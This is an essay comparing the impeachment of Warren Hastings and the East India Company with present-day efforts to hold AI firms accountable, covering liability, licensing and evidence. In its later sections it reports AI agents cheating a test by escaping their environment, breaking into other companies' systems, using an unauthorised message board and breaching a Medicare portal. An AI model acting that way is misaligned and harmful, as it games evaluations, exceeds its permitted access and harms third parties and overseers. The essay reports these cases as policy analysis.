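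There is good evidence that the Company's language changed, though less completely than Srivastava's summary suggests. When the directors petitioned against Fox's bill in 1783, they again spoke of their "rights and privileges". It is harder to show that the claim provoked the laws. The directors discussed their rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was already threatening them, so much of this talk may have been a response to regulation. Ilbert argues more simply that a government soon has to take financial responsibility for any chartered company that rules on a large scale, and then takes control. This explains the timing of the first intervention better than a change in the Company's idea of itself does. Srivastava's argument is more useful for explaining why Parliament kept asserting the Crown's sovereignty when it could have just limited dividends and audited accounts.

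### What the trial added

Admirers of the trial say it changed how the British governed India, even though the Lords acquitted Hastings. Hensher (2001), in *Within the law*, credits it with turning British rule from "a great buccaneering adventure" into an attempt to govern fairly. On this view, later officials had seen Parliament pursue the most powerful man in British India for years, at ruinous cost to him, and knew it might pursue them too. Hensher also sees the reforms of Lord Cornwallis, Governor-General from 1786 to 1793, as a response to Burke's demand for one standard of public conduct in Britain and India.

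Cornwallis raised officials' salaries and in return forbade those who governed or collected revenue to trade privately. This dealt with the problem the Regulating Act had left, since officials no longer needed a second income. He also had more power than Hastings, because he had refused to take the post unless he could overrule his council, and Parliament changed the law for him in 1786. But he also barred the children of British men and Indian women from the Company's employment, according to a passage from Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* reproduced in Isegoria's *Cornwallis’s mission was now to make sure that the same never happened* (2023). He removed many Indians from senior posts, on the ground that centuries of tyranny had corrupted them.

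It is hard to credit the trial with all this, because Cornwallis took the post two years before it opened. Burke's inquiries of the early 1780s may well have influenced the choice of a man known for honesty, but they would have had that influence even without an impeachment.

The claim that a company could rule in its own right disappeared, but Parliament had already rejected it in 1773, years before Hastings's trial. The trial is nonetheless said to have discredited the idea of companies as sovereigns. Burke read the Lords a statement in which Hastings traced the Company's rights over Benares to Mughal law, not to any Act of Parliament. Srivastava, writing in ProMarket, argues that Burke's reply outlasted the acquittal, as European states gradually stopped giving companies powers of war. Britain still chartered new companies to govern parts of Africa late in the nineteenth century, though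 it reserved the Crown's supremacy in their charters.

The historian and anthropologist Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that the trial put the blame on one man and so cleared the enterprise he had served. According to a review by Dodson (2007), Dirks thinks this "moral spectacle" made British rule look legitimate. Dirks also argues that from the 1790s the British treated Indian customs such as widow-burning as the scandal, rather than their own conquests. Cornwallis's treatment of Indian officials fits this account well, since he blamed Indians for corruption that Parliament had spent twenty years finding among the British.

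Dodson accepts in part the argument that the trial made the empire respectable, but objects that Pitt's Act and the rivalry with France were already doing so before the trial. The Nation goes further, noting that Russia, China, Napoleonic France and the United States were all expanding or consolidating their territory in the same period. Britain hardly needed a trial to find empire acceptable. These objections weaken the claim that the trial was the main cause, though it could still have given the British a reason to think well of their rule.

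Better evidence could separate some of the effects of Pitt's Act, Cornwallis's reforms and the trial. If Parliament had kept the sworn declarations of 1784, historians could see whether fortunes from India shrank after the Act, after Cornwallis raised salaries, or only once the trial had begun. Wills could partly replace those declarations. Historians could also compare Bengal with Madras and Bombay, since news of the trial reached all three at about the same time but Cornwallis's system spread beyond Bengal later. An improvement in Madras before that system arrived would point to the trial as the cause. Officials' private letters might show whether any refused a present or avoided a quarrel with an Indian ruler because of what had happened to Hastings.

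One could also judge the trial's deterrent effect by conduct that higher pay would not have changed, such as the coercion of Indian states, which was central to the Benares charge. Wellesley's annexations began within a few years of the verdict, which suggests the trial did little to deter a Governor-General who wanted territory.

Dirks's argument needs evidence of British public opinion, particularly whether criticism of the Company faded after 1784, during the trial or after the acquittal. One suggestive episode came in 1813, when Hastings, by then eighty, gave evidence to the Commons in support of the Company. The members of the House that had once impeached him stood as he entered.

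## What writers on AI take from the trial, and whether the comparison holds

Many writers who compare AI firms with the East India Company never mention Hastings. A few do, but none explains why the Lords acquitted him, though the reasons matter a good deal in deciding what the trial is a precedent for.

### Writers who use the trial itself

William Dalrymple gives the trial the most prominence, in a New York Times essay of August 2026 that DT Next reprinted. He opens with the crowds of February 1788, calls Hastings "the Elon Musk of 18th-century London", and argues that the largest technology companies are acquiring the powers of states. In his account, Britain's effort to control the Company started with the trial, but Burke lost, and it took another 63 years and a rebellion to show that "only robust legislation can tame corporations".

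The Regulating Act and Pitt's India Act both came before the trial, so Parliament did not try prosecution first and turn to legislation when it failed. Dalrymple's figure of 85 years for bringing the Company under control works only if counted from 1773. He also says that abolishing the Company broke its monopoly, which Parliament had already ended in 1813 and 1833. Still, legislation did control the Company in the end, so his conclusion may well be right.

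*How Should the State Interact Constitutionally with Corporations* (Beck-Samuels, 2020), written about technology platforms before the AI boom, draws two constitutional lessons from the trial. The state should use the law to protect people's natural rights against a powerful company, and it should assert its sovereignty by taking a share in the company's management. Beck-Samuels sees the first lesson applied in the European Union's 2018 data protection regulation. He thinks the second has become harder to apply, because a company's home state has the final say over how it is run. Australia could propose a law to make Facebook and Google pay its news publishers, but it could not change the management of either company.

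The first of these lessons comes from the losing side's argument, and the second mostly from the Acts of 1773 and 1784, which Parliament passed without a trial. Beck-Samuels's point about the home state is more useful. Indians could seek redress only from a Parliament in which they had no vote, and people outside the United States are in a somewhat similar position with American AI firms. They are better off in one respect, since their own governments can fine a foreign firm or shut it out.

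In December 2025 Josh Marshall, the founder of the American news site Talking Points Memo, wrote a post there comparing technology billionaires with the nabobs, whose ready cash bought seats in Parliament and drove up the cost of being rich. When readers asked what had become of the nabobs, he replied that Britain had used "a mix of regulatory oversight and legal prosecutions", and that the government gradually took over the Company's policy while the shareholders kept their profits. Marshall says he has no deep expertise, but his summary is closer to the record than Dalrymple's. He adds that Hastings's trial came up often during the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, because there have been so few contested impeachment trials. The lawyers in those cases wanted a precedent for how to try an office-holder, which has little to do with controlling companies.

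### Writers who invoke the Company

Stanger's *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) never mentions Hastings. She uses "the AI Raj" for private firms that take on public functions, an idea from her 2025 essay, excerpted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*. In that essay, she argued that the East India Company moved from trade to government so gradually that few contemporaries noticed, and that technology firms are now repeating the process in months. Her main example was Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff started with access to federal payment systems and reportedly gained the ability to alter government databases within weeks.

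However, Clive's speech to the Commons in 1769 shows that contemporaries noticed the Company had changed. Members knew what had happened but could not agree on what to do about it.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, does not mention Hastings either. In a Bloomberg column, republished by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), he describes the Company as a corporation that was also a sovereign, and warns that AI firms are competing for power as well as customers. He points out that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended a G7 summit and were treated like the peers of heads of government. *The Invisible Charter*, a self-described study of "colonial infrastructure", applies the comparison to countries that depend on AI they cannot audit, replicate or refuse.

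The Company's history also serves as a warning about AI systems themselves. By analogy, people might bring in a system to manage trade or finance and find that it had come to govern them, without any sudden seizure of power. The trial is little help against that danger because it relied on a defendant who could fear prison or disgrace.

CEI draws the opposite lesson, that the danger lay in entangling the Company with the state. In its account, Parliament appointed Hastings to raise revenue so that the Company could repay its loan, and this drew Parliament into the abuses for which Burke later impeached him. The think tank now criticizes the Trump administration's $8.9 billion stake in the chip maker Intel and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public fund to own half of the leading AI companies. It argues that a government with shares in a firm cannot regulate it neutrally, even if it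 promises to be a passive investor.

Parliament's claim on the Company's surplus after 1781 supports CEI's argument. But the Company had conquered Bengal and raised taxes there during a famine before the government lent it anything, and leaving it alone had not restrained it. CEI therefore has a stronger case against letting a regulator share in the profits than against regulation itself.

### The remark about bodies and souls

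No source supports Dalrymple's claim that Lord Thurlow summed up the trial by saying that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned", and therefore do as they like. *No body to incarcerate* (2025), a blog post about the quotation, traces it to John Poynder's *Literary Extracts*, the earliest printed source yet found, which was published in 1844, 38 years after Thurlow's death. Poynder gave his source only as "Miscellaneous", a label he explained in his preface could mean that he remembered reading something but could not find it again.

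A livelier version asks whether anyone ever expected a corporation to have a conscience. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations — No Soul to Damn, No Body to Kick* (2022) finds it in Archibald Alison's 1852 history of Europe. The idea that corporations lack souls is much older. The judge Edward Coke wrote that they "have no souls" in a decision that Lapham's Quarterly's *Miscellany* dates to 1613. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, notes that Pope Innocent IV forbade the excommunication of corporations in the thirteenth century because they had no soul to lose.

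Thurlow may still have made the remark, but he was no longer Lord Chancellor when the trial ended. It would also have been an odd summary of the prosecution of a man whom the Lords could have sent to prison. The remark applies better to the Company, which Parliament could not impeach.

### Where AI firms differ from the Company

No government has given an AI firm a charter to rule anyone. This matters because, according to research described by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2022), the state could insist before the nineteenth century that English and American corporations serve public purposes because it had given them their charters. A modern firm registers under a general law. Writers on AI disagree about how much the Company's charter allowed. Stanger says that in 1600 it permitted trading posts, negotiation and self-defence, and "nothing more", while Dalrymple says it authorised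 war and colonies from the start. Much of the Company's military power came from later grants, which were also made by the Crown.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that Burke's basic premise, that power over other people must serve those people, applies whether or not the power came from a charter. His claim that the Company answered to Parliament is harder to apply to AI firms, because it relied on Parliament's part in creating the Company's power. Parliament could also impose new terms every twenty years or so, when the Company needed its charter renewed, but AI firms face no such renewal unless a legislature creates one. Government contracts, such as the Pentagon's awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, give officials some leverage, but a firm can always decline the money.

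AI firms have no territory or army, whereas the East India Company had some 200,000 soldiers by 1803, by Dalrymple's count. In 2019 Dalrymple took comfort that Facebook had no regiments, but he now calls that conclusion "innocent". His main evidence is Musk's refusal in 2022 to provide Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Mukunda suggests that an AI company might not need soldiers, given how drones dominate the war in Ukraine.

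Starlink shows that a supplier can affect whether a military operation goes ahead. But it provides satellite internet, not AI, and withholding a service is a lesser power than sending troops to collect taxes. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, concedes that technology companies may lack the Company's economic and military power but suggests that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. Even if that is true, the Lords did not try Hastings for influence. The articles on Benares and the Begums concerned an arrest, a ruinous fine and the seizure of a treasure, and AI firms have no comparable powers.

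Another difference is that the Company held a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia, whereas several AI firms sell similar products. Mukunda argues that investors have valued these firms so highly that the prices make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly. If none does, he says, the firms will compete for power with one another and with the state, which could make matters worse. The Company's history gives some support to this point about competition, because rivalry with the French helped to turn the Company from trade to war.

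Unlike Bengal's taxpayers, an AI firm's customers can switch to a competitor. Stanger thinks they are less free to switch than they seem, because they cannot transfer the history and corrections they have built up with one firm's system to another's. This is an inconvenience rather than subjection, though it could become more serious as people rely on these systems for more of their work. Competition does less to protect people harmed by an AI system they never chose to use.

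The closest similarity is in political money. Dalrymple and Mukunda both point to the many members of Parliament who held Company stock. As a modern parallel, Dalrymple cites the $290 million Musk spent on American elections in 2024, before he received a powerful government position. Mukunda cites a 2026 New York congressional primary on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues that the spending will still have frightened other politicians. Hastings's case suggests the influence of such spending has limits, since Pitt supported the Benares charge even though Company men had helped pay for his election.

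### What could take the place of impeachment

The Commons could impeach Hastings even though a private company employed him. The American Constitution limits impeachment to federal office-holders, so Congress could not impeach the head of an AI firm. The nearest substitutes are criminal liability, legislative hearings and licensing.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) starts from an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards tried to cheat on the test by escaping their test environment and breaking into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits. An AI system is not a legal person, and corporate criminal liability generally requires a human employee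 with a guilty mind.

He proposes a new offence based on Britain's 2023 law against failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving it had taken reasonable precautions.

This would remove the managers' worst difficulty, proving why Hastings had acted as he did. But it could revive another argument from the trial. Many historians excuse Hastings partly because his colleagues did much the same. If a court judged a firm's precautions by what other AI firms usually do, poor practice throughout the industry could become a defence. A legislature would need to set a standard that did not depend on what firms already do.

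The impeachment also targeted only one man, and prosecuting an individual can leave the organisation unchanged. Coffee explains why fining the organisation may not work either. To deter a crime, the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction must exceed the expected gain. If a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8 per cent chance of conviction, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, more than the company is worth. The largest AI firms could pay far bigger fines, but shareholders who had done nothing wrong would bear much of the cost.

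Coffee therefore recommends pursuing the company and the responsible executives together. The same evidence often applies to both, and each has a reason to testify against the other in return for a lighter sentence. No such incentive existed in 1788, when only Hastings was on trial. Slabe notes that American law already allows some personal liability. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, without requiring that the officers had taken part in it or known about it.

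Hearings can gather evidence for later laws, as the Commons' inquiries into the East India Company did, though they punish nobody. In her 2025 essay, Stanger objects that a hearing takes months or years from subpoena to report, while a company can change its software overnight.

Licensing comes closest to the old charter renewals, because a firm would need permission to keep operating. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test new models before release, with passing eventually becoming a condition of deployment in the United States. He based the proposal on the financial industry's self-regulator. Stanger objects that such a body would depend on the firms it judged. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million in funding but had no say when Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on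 speech in January 2025. The Company's General Court had a similar weakness, because the shareholders who supervised the directors also depended on the dividends.

### Evidence and proof in 2026

None of these writers compares the managers' trouble with evidence to that of people investigating AI firms today, though the two have much in common. The managers relied on what Hastings had reported to the directors, and he refused to hand over his private papers. Outsiders likewise learn about failures inside AI firms largely from the firms themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. Slabe cites a legal analysis which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

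Some investigators now have better access to AI firms than the managers had to Hastings's papers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The Board of Control had more access than METR does, because the law entitled it to see all the Company's papers, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent.

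Governments may also hear of an incident late. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. In Hastings's day, news was delayed by the voyage from Calcutta, which no law could have shortened. Distance cannot explain a three-month delay in 2026, so the time must have gone on detecting the breach or deciding to report it, and a law could shorten the time taken to decide.

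The evidence about AI firms is often much fuller than anything Burke had. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could establish that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board and that around 700 had joined the July attack. The harder problem is deciding who may see the records.

The burden of proof is a second similarity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would then be in much the same position as the managers, who had to prove their case from records the other side had produced. Slabe would put the burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

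The comparison is weaker on what the defendant stands to lose. Hastings faced prison and a heavy fine for things he had already done, which was a good reason to demand strict proof. A firm that has to delay a model loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors. The best defence of Hastings's acquittal therefore gives little support to requiring equally strict proof before blocking a model. But if very little proof were required, officials could use the rule against a firm they disliked.

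### Whether the state is a trustworthy check

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that danger more plausible. As Dalrymple recounts it, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic last winter to let it use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the courts in August 2026.

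Dalrymple compares this with the Regulating Act of 1773, but with the roles reversed, since Parliament intervened to restrain a company's violence while the Trump administration wanted to remove restraints that a company had placed on itself. This is too generous to Parliament, which also wanted the company to repay its loan. The Pentagon also has a reasonable case that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should decide how an army fights, and that a company that sets limits on military policy is using the sort of private power Dalrymple warns about. But that argument better justifies finding another supplier than declaring Anthropic a security risk.

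The government's new reviews of AI models are also hard for the public to judge. Under an executive order of June 2026, AI companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models qualify. Stanger reports that officials circulated the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and will not publish it. Secrecy may be necessary for tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks, but it is harder to justify for the rules for the reviews as a whole. Burke similarly complained that the judges advised the Lords in private.

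Dalrymple also cites China as proof that states can master corporations. In 2020 the Chinese authorities cancelled the stock market flotation of Ant Group, worth more than $310 billion, days after its co-founder Jack Ma criticised the country's financial regulators. They later fined Alibaba, his other company, $2.75 billion. The Chinese government's power over companies does not make the government or the companies accountable to the people they affect. British ministers gained similar power over the Company, and soon used it to favour the Nawab of Arcot's creditors.
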